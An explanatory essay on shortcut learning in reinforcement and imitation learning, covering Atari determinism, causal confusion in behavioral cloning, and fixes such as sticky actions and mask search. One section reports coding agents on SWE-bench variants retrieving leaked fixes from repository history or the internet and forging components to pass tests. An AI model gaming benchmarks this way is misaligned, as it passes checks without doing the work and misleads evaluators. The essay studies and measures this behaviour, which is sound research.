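Repetition let the masked agents in *River Raid* play without seeing the river. In a fully repeatable game, an agent could ignore the screen altogether. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and every game starts in the same state in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software many researchers use to train agents on Atari games. The same sequence of joystick moves therefore always leads to the same result.

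*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes open-loop policies, which play back a fixed sequence of actions, from closed-loop policies, which react to what happens. An open-loop policy relies on the number of steps since the game began, an artifact that appears nowhere on the screen.

### Memorized games and sticky actions

To show how far memorization can go, Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute:

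1. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried as a path in a tree. Because the game is deterministic, one try is enough to learn what an action does at a given point.
2. It works backward from the ends of the paths to calculate the highest total reward it can reach from each point.
3. It plays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to search for a better one.

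The Brute learns nothing about what the screen means and can't apply what it learned on one path to a similar situation on another. Yet in an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The researchers' remedy is sticky actions, which randomize the timing of the agent's moves. At every frame, the game executes the agent's chosen action $a$ with probability $1-\varsigma$ and otherwise repeats the previously executed action:

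$$A_t=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability }1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability }\varsigma\end{cases}$$

The recommended probability of repeating the previous action is $\varsigma=0.25$. The probability of exactly $k$ repeats before a new action takes effect is then $0.25^k\cdot 0.75$, and the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 1/180 of a second. This is enough to ruin an exact sequence, because a sequence that changes action $n$ times runs exactly as planned with probability $0.75^n$, which is 5.6% for ten changes and about 3 in ten trillion for a hundred. An agent that looks at the screen every four frames is barely affected, because its new action fails to take effect before its next decision only $0.25^4$, or 0.4%, of the time.

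The average scores fit this calculation. DQN here is the neural network method described earlier:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

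But each algorithm was tested under the same conditions it had trained in, so the table doesn't show how much a DQN agent trained in the deterministic game relies on repetition. DQN can evidently learn to react when a game is random, but it might still memorize a deterministic one. Machado and colleagues reproduce more direct evidence from Hausknecht and Stone, who used a different learning method. Agents that had memorized the deterministic games did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Agents trained with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust.

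Many researchers had instead started each game with a random number of idle steps, in which the agent does nothing. This prevents an agent from using a single memorized sequence of actions, but the game is still deterministic after the idle steps. With up to 30 idle steps, there are only 31 possible starts, and an agent could memorize a sequence for each. In *Freeway*, the idle steps have no effect.

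Sticky actions leave much of the repetition in place. They have no effect while an agent keeps pressing the same direction, so a memorized plan can still work if it changes direction rarely and tolerates small timing errors. They also don't change level layouts or on-screen correlations. The opponent's paddle in *Pong* still follows the ball, and the timer in the *Sonic* benchmark remained a useful cue even though the benchmark randomly delays actions in a similar way.

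### The "kill shot" in Pong

Greydanus and colleagues suspected from saliency maps that a neural network agent had also exploited determinism. Their *Pong* agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary videos, the researchers thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But while the agent was positioning itself for the shot, the maps highlighted little except its own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, they highlighted the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this opponent.

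An agent repeating a rehearsed shot could produce such maps, but so could one that follows the ball. Because the ball travels in a straight line between bounces, an agent with a memory can predict its path from earlier frames, and blurring only the latest frame may barely change the prediction. Greydanus and colleagues also found that slightly weakening the agent's memory had the largest effect just before the ball hit the paddle, which is consistent with either explanation.

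It is also unclear whether the game was deterministic. The researchers used the OpenAI Gym toolkit, which made each action last a random number of frames, according to Machado and colleagues. If their version did this, repeating an exact sequence of moves would not have worked reliably.

Moving the ball slightly in mid-flight could separate the two explanations. An agent that follows the ball would adjust, while one repeating a rehearsed shot would miss. Greydanus and colleagues did not report such a test.

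### A million points from a bug in Q*bert

Some faults in a game appear only after an unusual series of moves. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found one in *Q\*bert*, where the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid. They trained networks with an evolution strategy. Each round, the algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, has each play an episode, and moves the network's weights toward a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

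One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game didn't advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the agent collected close to a million points.

They evaluated this network 30 times, varying the number of idle steps at the start of the game. It averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, while networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The average is misleading, though, because 22 of the 30 games ended with a low score. If eight games had earned a million points each and the others nothing, the average would have been about 267,000 and the standard deviation about 442,000, close to the reported values.

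The many failures suggest that the bug depends on precise timing. Machado and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit bugs in *Q\*bert* with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, which is one reason they prefer sticky actions to random starts. Sticky actions would probably make such a bug harder to trigger, but an agent could still use a bug that tolerates imprecise timing.

They might also do little against another strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in the same game. The agent waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely. The strategy relied on the game's scoring rules rather than a bug.

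Both strategies are reward hacking. Treating a glitch as a signal is a different problem, which can occur even when the reward is entirely correct. Suppose an agent learned to change its strategy whenever platforms blink, because blinking always accompanied some important event in training. It would act badly if the platforms blinked for another reason.

The *Q\*bert* scores don't show whether the agent used the blinking as a cue. A researcher could test this by making the platforms blink in an ordinary game and checking whether the agent acts differently. To test whether the points came from the bug, the researcher could fix the bug but keep the blinking.

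### When a clock belongs in the observation

A clock can be an artifact or necessary information, depending on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the need for one with a tiny task called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there costs 1. In an episode of ten steps, jumping at the last step earns 1, but jumping at the first earns $1-9=-8$. State A looks the same at every step, so an agent without a clock or a memory does best by never jumping.

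In a more realistic example, a car is stuck in a queue nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80%, but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. An agent that saw the remaining time learned when overtaking was worth the risk, given its distance from the exit.

An agent can learn the wrong behavior from the same clock if the time limit exists only to make training convenient. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of 300 steps and showed it the remaining time. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This maximizes the distance covered in 300 steps, but a robot meant to keep going would fall over.

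For tasks without a natural time limit, they instead leave out the clock and change how the agent learns from the last step of an episode. The agent estimates the value $v(s)$ of each state, meaning the future reward to expect from it. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it adjusts its estimate for the previous state toward

$$y=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the task itself has ended}\\ r+\gamma v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit}\end{cases}$$

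An agent that uses only $r$ as its target at the time limit learns as if no further reward were possible. With the corrected target, the robot, trained in 200-step episodes, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

An agent can use a clock to track its progress when its position can be inferred from the time. Pardo and colleagues note that if a task has a fixed start and no randomness, an optimal policy can rely on time alone. The agent can then use the clock to find the next step in a memorized sequence, and it could use the *Sonic* timer the same way. As with the *Sonic* scoreboard, hiding the clock may leave other cues to the time, such as the distance traveled.

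One way to tell the two uses apart is to ask whether the best action would change if only the clock changed. It would in the Last Moment problem, but not at most obstacles in *Sonic*. Designers can preserve the legitimate information by displaying the time remaining while varying the time limit and starting position. A reading of 50 steps then shows how urgent the situation is but gives little information about the agent's position.

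### Answers left in coding benchmarks

In coding benchmarks, the environment can contain the answer, much as the hint pixels did in the Atari experiment. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the original SWE-bench takes its problems from bugs that open-source developers have already fixed. An agent receives a bug description and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it can't see. But a code repository also stores a history of changes, and restoring the old files does not necessarily delete the later versions.

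In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset, found that agents were searching this later history. The fix is an artifact, since an agent working on a new bug would not have it. Using it is also reward hacking, because the agent passes the tests without working out a solution.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "solution contamination". It searched its own older logs and found few successful cases. On SWE-bench Verified, one of five models had used newer code from the internet to solve 2 of 498 tasks. Another had viewed later changes in the history, but never the fix for its own task. Unsuccessful attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common. In a cybersecurity benchmark, agents also found an answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

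*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, still contained later history because the cleaning code worked only on Python projects. After the researchers removed that history, none of eight models scored higher, and the largest drop was 8.0 percentage points.

An agent may look up an answer even when it could solve the task without it. In 2026, Jain, at the coding-software company Cursor, audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, and found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. The model solved 87.1% of tasks, so those solutions made up about 55 percentage points of its score. But when Jain's team sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve most of the tasks for which it had looked up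 the answer. Auditors can therefore read the logs to count how often an agent uses a leak, but they learn how much its score depends on the leak by closing it.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, removed later history from SWE-bench Multilingual and then switched network access on or off. In a separate condition, they told agents to develop their own solutions and not look for existing ones:

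| Model | Solved, network on | Solved, network off | Attempted a shortcut, network on | Attempted a shortcut, network off | Attempted despite the instruction, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 60.7% | 58.7% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 13.8% |

Closing the network lowered the scores but barely changed how often the agents tried shortcuts. This is partly because shortcuts here include writing down a fix remembered from training, which no network setting can block. The same three models also judged the logs by majority vote. For attempts by the Qwen model, they agreed with human reviewers 87.8% of the time.

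In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a more thorough repair of SWE-Bench Pro, which had also leaked later history. They removed that history, blocked all network access except the connection to the model, and tested each proposed code change in a fresh copy of the environment. These tests exposed agents that had passed in the original environment by forging missing software components outside their submitted changes.

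Before the repair, one model had copied published fixes word for word on 351 tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, which hosts the code, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Some of the losses could be chance, since agents don't solve the same tasks every time. But chance probably explains only a small part of such losses, because in a parallel repair that Dan and colleagues cite, 186 of a model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

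The researchers also corrected or removed many faulty tasks. On the 642 that remain, the best system solves 99.4% without access to the leaked fixes. It may still have memorized some of these fixes, because they are older than the models.

Removing the answer from a benchmark doesn't stop agents from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks in an environment without later history or network access. Nearly all the models still searched for the fix, mostly on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, although Jain had found that it retrieved most of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. An agent's tendency to search may therefore depend on its instructions and on what it can access.

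Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study did not examine their training. The models might also be imitating programmers, who often look for existing fixes when they get stuck. Training one copy of a model in environments that leak answers and another in environments that don't would test Gui's explanation directly.

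## The brake light: finding the causes of an expert's actions

An expert's recordings can also reveal the action that an imitator is supposed to work out. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive by behavioral cloning. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The other brakes only when the light is on, and because the light stays off until it brakes, it fails to brake when it should.

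High accuracy on the recordings can hide the problem. Suppose that in every 200 frames of video the driver brakes for 50 frames in a row, and that the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is 99% accurate on the recordings, but it never starts to brake when it drives by itself.

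De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and later researchers mostly call it causal confusion. Its telltale sign is that the policy drives worse when given more information.

### Seeing the light and setting the light

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the brake light, the relevant part is

$$\text{light}_t\leftarrow\text{braking}_{t-1}\leftarrow\text{pedestrian}_{t-1}\rightarrow\text{pedestrian}_t\rightarrow\text{braking}_t$$

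The brake light and the driver's braking correlate because both depend on what happened a moment earlier, but the causal diagram has no arrow from the light to the braking. In the general diagram, the observation $X^t$ consists of several variables. Some of them cause the expert's action $A^t$, and the rest are nuisance variables. The confounder $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$ consists of the previous observation and action, and it influences every variable in $X^t$.

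Behavioral cloning estimates $p(A\mid X)$, the probability of each expert action when the observation happens to be $X$. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy needs $p(A\mid do(X))$ instead, where $do(X)$ means that somebody sets $X$ from outside. The frame counts above show how much these can differ:

| Brake light | Probability of braking when the light is seen in this state | Probability of braking when somebody sets the light |
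|---|---|---|
| On | 49/50 = 98% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Off | 1/150 = 0.7% | 50/200 = 25% |

Setting the light makes no difference because the driver doesn't react to it. The second column matters once the imitator drives, since its own actions then determine the light and the old correlation no longer holds.

A standard method for finding the causes from the recordings tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once $Z^t$ is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on *MountainCar*, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, with the previous action added to the observation. The two true causes, which describe the car's motion, shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.654 bits. Given $Z^t$, these values fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the method would find no causes of the expert's actions.

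It fails because the car's current position and velocity follow exactly from the previous ones and the previous action. Once those are known, the current values add no information, even though the expert acts on them. The true remaining information is therefore zero for all three variables, and the small positive values are probably estimation error. Many environments have parts that change this predictably, so de Haan and colleagues turned to interventions.

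### Adding the previous action to five tasks

They first needed tasks with a known nuisance variable, so they used *MountainCar*, the simulated one-legged robot *Hopper*, and the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. In the "confounded" version of each task, the observation included the previous action, either as an extra entry in the list of variables or as a small number drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, the extra entry was random noise and the screen had no number.

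The networks had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's reward. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In *Pong*, the confounded policy predicted the expert's actions better on recordings held out from training but earned less reward when it played. Choosing the policy with the lower validation loss would therefore have selected the one that played worse.

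The number on the screen resembles the hint pixels from the earlier Atari experiment, but it shows the last action instead of the right one. When the agent plays, the number is still accurate because it shows the agent's own last action, so a policy that copies the number will repeat any mistake it makes. Past frames can also reveal the previous action, which causes similar problems for driving and robot policies that receive a history.

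### Searching over masks

With $n$ variables, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues represent each set by a mask $G$, a list of ones for the variables the policy may use and zeros for the others. Their method works as follows:

1. Train one network to predict the expert's actions under all masks, drawing a new mask at random throughout training. The policy for mask $G$ is

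$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G])$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so hidden variables become zero. The network also receives $G$ as input, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value is actually zero.

2. Pick a mask, let the policy run for one episode with it, and record the total reward $R_G$.

3. Fit a linear score, $w_1G_1+\dots+w_nG_n+b$, to the rewards collected so far.

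4. Draw the next mask, keeping variable $i$ with probability $\sigma(w_i/\tau)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Repeat from step 2.

5. At the end, keep the mask with the highest score, which contains every variable with a positive weight.

The network's parameters don't change after step 1. The reward is used only to choose among policies the network has already learned from the demonstrations.

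For example, suppose a driving policy can see three variables: whether a pedestrian is in the road ($G_1$), whether the traffic light is red ($G_2$), and whether the brake light is on ($G_3$). An episode has ten occasions to stop, six for pedestrians and four for red lights, and the reward is the number of correct stops. Assume that a policy that sees the brake light always copies it, and so never brakes:

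| What the policy sees | Correct stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Pedestrians | 6 |
| Traffic lights | 4 |
| Pedestrians and traffic lights | 10 |
| The brake light, with or without the others | 0 |

If each of the eight masks runs once, the weight of a variable is the average reward when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. For pedestrians, that is $(6+10+0+0)/4-(0+4+0+0)/4=3$. The full fit is

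$$R_G\approx 2.5+3G_1+2G_2-5G_3$$

The best mask shows pedestrians and traffic lights and hides the brake light. With $\tau=1$, the next mask would include pedestrians with a probability of 95%, traffic lights with 88% and the brake light with 0.7%.

The linear score predicts 7.5 stops for the best mask instead of 10, but it still ranks that mask first. It needs few trials because it has only 31 numbers to estimate with 30 variables, even though there are more than a billion possible masks. However, it can't represent a variable that helps only when another one is hidden, so in such cases the search could settle on the wrong mask.

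Another version of the method asks the expert questions instead of using the reward. It runs policies with random masks, collects the situations in which their actions differ most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then favors masks whose policies' actions match the answers. In the driving example, a useful question would show a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. If the expert answers "brake", the answer counts against every mask that includes the brake light.

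### What the search achieved

On *MountainCar* and *Hopper*, the search by reward identified the true causes and came close to the original policies' reward after tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues compared it with GAIL, which trains a policy in the environment until a second network can no longer distinguish its behavior from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on *Hopper*, but the previous action made no significant difference to how it learned, so it avoided the confusion without searching for causes.

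Because the Atari games don't come with a list of variables, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a few numbers and reconstructs the frame from them. It used 30 numbers for *Pong* and *Enduro* and 50 for *UpNDown*. The compression itself lowered the rewards somewhat. Compared with original policies that used the same compression, the search did equally well in *Pong* and *UpNDown* and recovered part of the loss in *Enduro*.

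To see what the search had found in *Pong*, the researchers randomized the variables it had classed as nuisances and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the number changed or became unreadable. When they did the same with a random mask of equal size, the ball and paddles changed too. The reconstructions are better evidence than the reward alone because they show that the selected policy had lost access to the cue and kept what it needed to play.

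Asking the expert questions worked less well. On *MountainCar* and *Hopper*, it closed part of the gap with far fewer questions than DAgger, a method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the situations the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on *MountainCar* and tens of thousands on *Hopper* to reach similar rewards. The questions were ineffective on the Atari games, which the researchers think is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

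The method also depends on having a separate variable for each property. To test this, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the three *MountainCar* variables, so that each new variable was a mixture of the old ones:

| Search method | Reward with separate variables | Reward with mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of trials | −137 | −145 |
| 20 questions to the expert | −140 | −165 |

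Mixing causes a problem in the worked example from the first section because no mask can then remove the cue and keep the true feature. Suppose the policy observes $u=(x+c)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(x-c)/\sqrt2$ instead of the true feature $x$ and the cue $c$. In training $x=c$, so $v$ is always zero and only $u$ is useful. A policy that receives only $u$ has to respond to $x$ and $c$ equally, which fixes $\alpha$ at 0.5. A policy that receives both $u$ and $v$ can use any $\alpha$, as before.

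### Dropping objects and following the expert's eyes

Trial runs can be dangerous or expensive, so later methods tried to reduce causal confusion using recordings alone. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found that a cloned *Pong* policy relied on the displayed score. Policies trained with the score masked played well, and those trained on ordinary images played poorly, whether or not the score was visible during play.

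The OREO method hides whole objects at random during training. It first trains an autoencoder that assigns one of 512 codes to each cell of a coarse grid over the image. Cells that show similar things, such as the two paddles in *Pong*, tend to receive the same or similar codes. While training the policy, OREO drops each code with probability 0.5, hiding every cell with that code, and doubles the remaining values to compensate. The policy therefore can't depend on any single object always being visible.

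Park and colleagues tested it on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. Scores are on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%:

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Mask search without trial runs | 71.7% | 36.2% |
| Dropping square blocks of the image features | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

De Haan and colleagues' method did no better than plain cloning when it could not try out its masks, so its benefit came from the trials. OREO had the best score in 15 games, but its median was only slightly higher than that of a method that drops blocks without regard to objects. It also did worse than plain cloning in a few games, such as *Asterix* (181 points against 292).

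Random dropping spreads a policy's reliance over several features without identifying the right one. Take the policy $w_xx+w_cc$ with $x=c=s$ in training, keep each input with probability 0.5 and double it when kept. The expected squared error is

$$(w_x+w_c-1)^2+w_x^2+w_c^2$$

The minimum is at $w_x=w_c=1/3$, whatever the initial weights were. This prevents the policy from relying on the cue alone, but if the cue is wrong, the output is zero. With two true features and one cue, all three weights are 1/4, and the output when the cue is wrong is $s/4$, which still has the right sign. Dropping therefore helps most when several true features together outweigh the cue.

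Another source of information is where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements while they played 15 Atari games and drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. From the gaze points around each moment, the researchers built a map $g$ of the areas the person was attending to. They then added a penalty to the usual cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}+\lambda\,\|\phi(\psi(o))-g\|^2$$

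The network's image features are $\psi(o)$, and $\phi$ turns them into a map of where they are most active. The penalty is small when this map matches the gaze map. The policy needs gaze data only during training.

The approach assumes that changing the irrelevant parts of the scene would not change where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold, because people get distracted. A driver might well glance at the speedometer, which is close to the brake light.

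With the previous action on the screen, GABRIL's Atari scores were on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning's, compared with 11.3% for OREO. Combining GABRIL with an older method that uses gaze to decide which features to drop raised the gain to 32.7%. In the ordinary games, GABRIL and OREO both gained 13.0%, so gaze helped more where there was a planted cue. In CARLA, the gains were 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. The much larger figures in the paper's abstract, 179% and 76%, compare GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods.

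The averages don't show how much of the damage GABRIL repaired, which varied by game. In *Frostbite*, showing the previous action as a number on the screen lowered plain cloning's score from 1,652 to 991. GABRIL scored 1,602 with the number there, recovering about 92% of the loss. In *Q\*bert*, cloning fell from 8,646 to 3,597 and GABRIL reached 5,840, recovering about 44%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design the method for confusion that arises over time, when a policy infers its past actions from earlier frames.

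### When the expert sees something the imitator can't

So far the imitator has had all the information it needs, plus something misleading. A different problem arises when it can't see something the expert acted on. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a policy that learns from drone footage of a highway. The human drivers watched the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show those lights.

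In a simplified version, the car in front slows down half the time. The driver accelerates exactly when that car doesn't slow down, which is always right and earns a reward of $\alpha$. The imitator sees only that the driver accelerates half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns $0.5\alpha$ on average. More footage won't help, because the recordings don't show the tail light.

Whether imitation can succeed in such cases depends on the causal diagram. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim developed a test in work from 2020 and 2021, and Bareinboim and colleagues call it the imitation backdoor condition. A backdoor path connects an action to the outcome through an arrow that points into the action, like the path from acceleration back to the tail light and on to the distance between the cars. The imitator needs to find a set of inputs for each action such that one of two things is true:

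- The inputs block every backdoor path between the action and the outcome.
- The action no longer affects the outcome once the later actions follow the imitator's policy.

If such sets exist, cloning the expert's actions from only those inputs achieves the expert's expected reward. This holds for every environment that fits the diagram and for any reward that depends on the outcome, even though the imitator has no access to the reward. The condition is also necessary when the imitator may use everything that precedes each action. Without such sets, every cloned policy falls short in at least one environment that fits the diagram.

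That describes the worst case. Bareinboim and colleagues also generated 10,000 random environments for each of four diagrams. For the three diagrams that met the condition, the average gap between imitator and expert was 0.04% to 0.05% with the recommended inputs and 0.05% to 0.27% with two simpler choices of inputs. For the fourth diagram, which failed the condition, the average gap with the simpler choices was only 0.19%, so failing the condition removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause a large loss.

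An input can also create a misleading correlation. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a four-legged robot in a maze whose compass is disturbed by wind. The imitator can see the compass but not the wind or the robot's true orientation. Wind and orientation are independent, but they become correlated once the compass reading is known. If the compass reads 90 degrees and the robot faces 70, the wind must have caused the other 20. A policy that uses the compass therefore picks up a correlation between the wind and the expert's turns, and that correlation changes when the wind does.

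The causal methods in this study leave out the compass and use the robot's position, joint angles and velocities. In a second task, a simulated humanoid has a vibration sensor that responds to hidden tremors, and the causal methods leave out that sensor. Tagor and colleagues compared each method with an otherwise identical version that used every input. One of the methods, SQIL, lets the agent practice in the environment and gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the agent's own. The following are success rates after the hidden conditions changed:

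| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Ordinary cloning | Causal SQIL | Ordinary SQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 5.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

The differences are very large for the four-legged robot, but for cloning in the humanoid's large maze, the difference is within the margin of error. The researchers also gave the causal versions a large advantage by supplying the correct causal diagram. The method can't identify the compass as the problem from the recordings, and once someone knows that it is, leaving it out is an ordinary cue ablation.

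Other recent work replaces a full diagram with narrower assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish hidden factors that the expert knows from noise that the expert doesn't know either. In their example of airline ticket prices, experts know about seasonal demand, while fluctuating operating costs alter the final price without their knowledge. The recorded action is

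$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u^o_t)+u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $u^o_t$ is what only the expert sees and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. Plain cloning also learns the part of the noise that it can predict from recent history. The researchers assume that noise more than some number of steps $k$ apart is independent. They then look for a policy $\pi_h$ whose errors can't be predicted from the older history $h_{t-k}$:

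$$\mathbb{E}[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}]=0$$

The recent noise is unrelated to the older history, so it averages out. The older history is what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that affects the inputs but is unrelated to the noise. It becomes less useful as $k$ grows, because older events carry less information about the present. The policy also can't fully match the expert, since it can only infer $u^o_t$ from the history.

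In medicine, the imitator may have only noisy measurements of what the expert acts on. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a policy that learns from doctors in one hospital and then works in another, where the devices have a different calibration. They show that cloning can stay biased however many recordings there are, whether or not the policy uses the measurements. They aim instead for the action that the doctor would choose most often if somebody set the observed state to $s$ and the hidden condition varied as it does among patients:

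$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(s)=\arg\max_a\,p(A_t=a\mid do(S_t=s))$$

This target doesn't depend on how the devices measure the hidden condition, so new calibration alone can't change it. It can still change if the second hospital has sicker patients. It also leaves out what the measurements show about an individual patient, which is useful while the devices stay the same.

### Learning from one's own actions

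Agents that learn by trial and error might escape these problems because they choose their own actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that in one sense they do. Their example is a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores if the player is healthy and the goalie isn't, and each is healthy half the time.

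A coach who watches players shoot near the goal will see half of the shots go in, because only healthy players shoot. If the coach orders a nearby player of unknown health to shoot, the chance is only $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. Players who learn from their own shots don't make this mistake, because they know whether they were healthy. In general, an agent that observes everything that influences its own actions can estimate their effects correctly from experience:

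$$P(R\mid o,a)=P(R\mid o,do(a))$$

This equation describes interventions on the action $a$, but reliance on an artifact concerns what happens when part of the observation $o$ changes. In the example from the first section, an agent that tries both actions in every training situation learns the true effect of each, but it still can't tell whether to follow $x$ or $c$, because the two never differ. The timer in *Sonic* and the right-hand wall in CoinRun could mislead agents that had learned entirely from their own actions.

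Trial and error does protect an agent from relying on a cue that its own actions produce. An agent that waits for the brake light before braking never brakes, loses reward and has to learn something else. This is probably why the previous action didn't confuse GAIL, which also learns by acting in the environment.

The compass experiment shows the limit of this protection. GAIL, SQIL and a third method all practiced in the maze, but under the same distribution of wind as in the expert's recordings. During training, the versions that used the compass got about as much reward as the causal versions and sometimes appeared to do better. Their success rates dropped to zero only when the wind changed, and the agents could not change the wind themselves.

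## Policies that copy their own past actions

An imitator can use its previous action as a cue even if no brake light or on-screen number shows it. Imitators often need past frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving. But two camera frames taken a moment apart also show whether the driver's own car was slowing down, and so roughly what the driver was doing. Experts act smoothly, so their next action is usually the same as their last.

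Suppose a driver brakes for 20 steps in a row out of every 1,000. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the two steps where the action changes, so it is 99.8% accurate on the recordings. But like the policy that copied the brake light, it never starts to brake when it drives by itself. A policy that watches the road and misjudges five scattered steps in every 1,000 would drive far better, but it is only 99.5% accurate, so training favors the policy that copies.

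### Driving with and without history

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of history on driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They trained the policies to imitate the game's own navigation system, using 2.5 million frames. The policies took as input the view from the car and an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the map also showed where the car had recently been.

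| Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far before an intervention. "Perplexity" here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action, so adding history raised the typical probability from about 37% to 43%. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the same pattern appeared when the map always had north at the top.

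De Haan and colleagues cite these results as strong evidence of causal confusion, but Wang and colleagues attributed them to overfitting to the expert's data. The experiment doesn't show that the policy was copying its past actions, because nobody altered the displayed path to see whether the policy's actions changed to match it.

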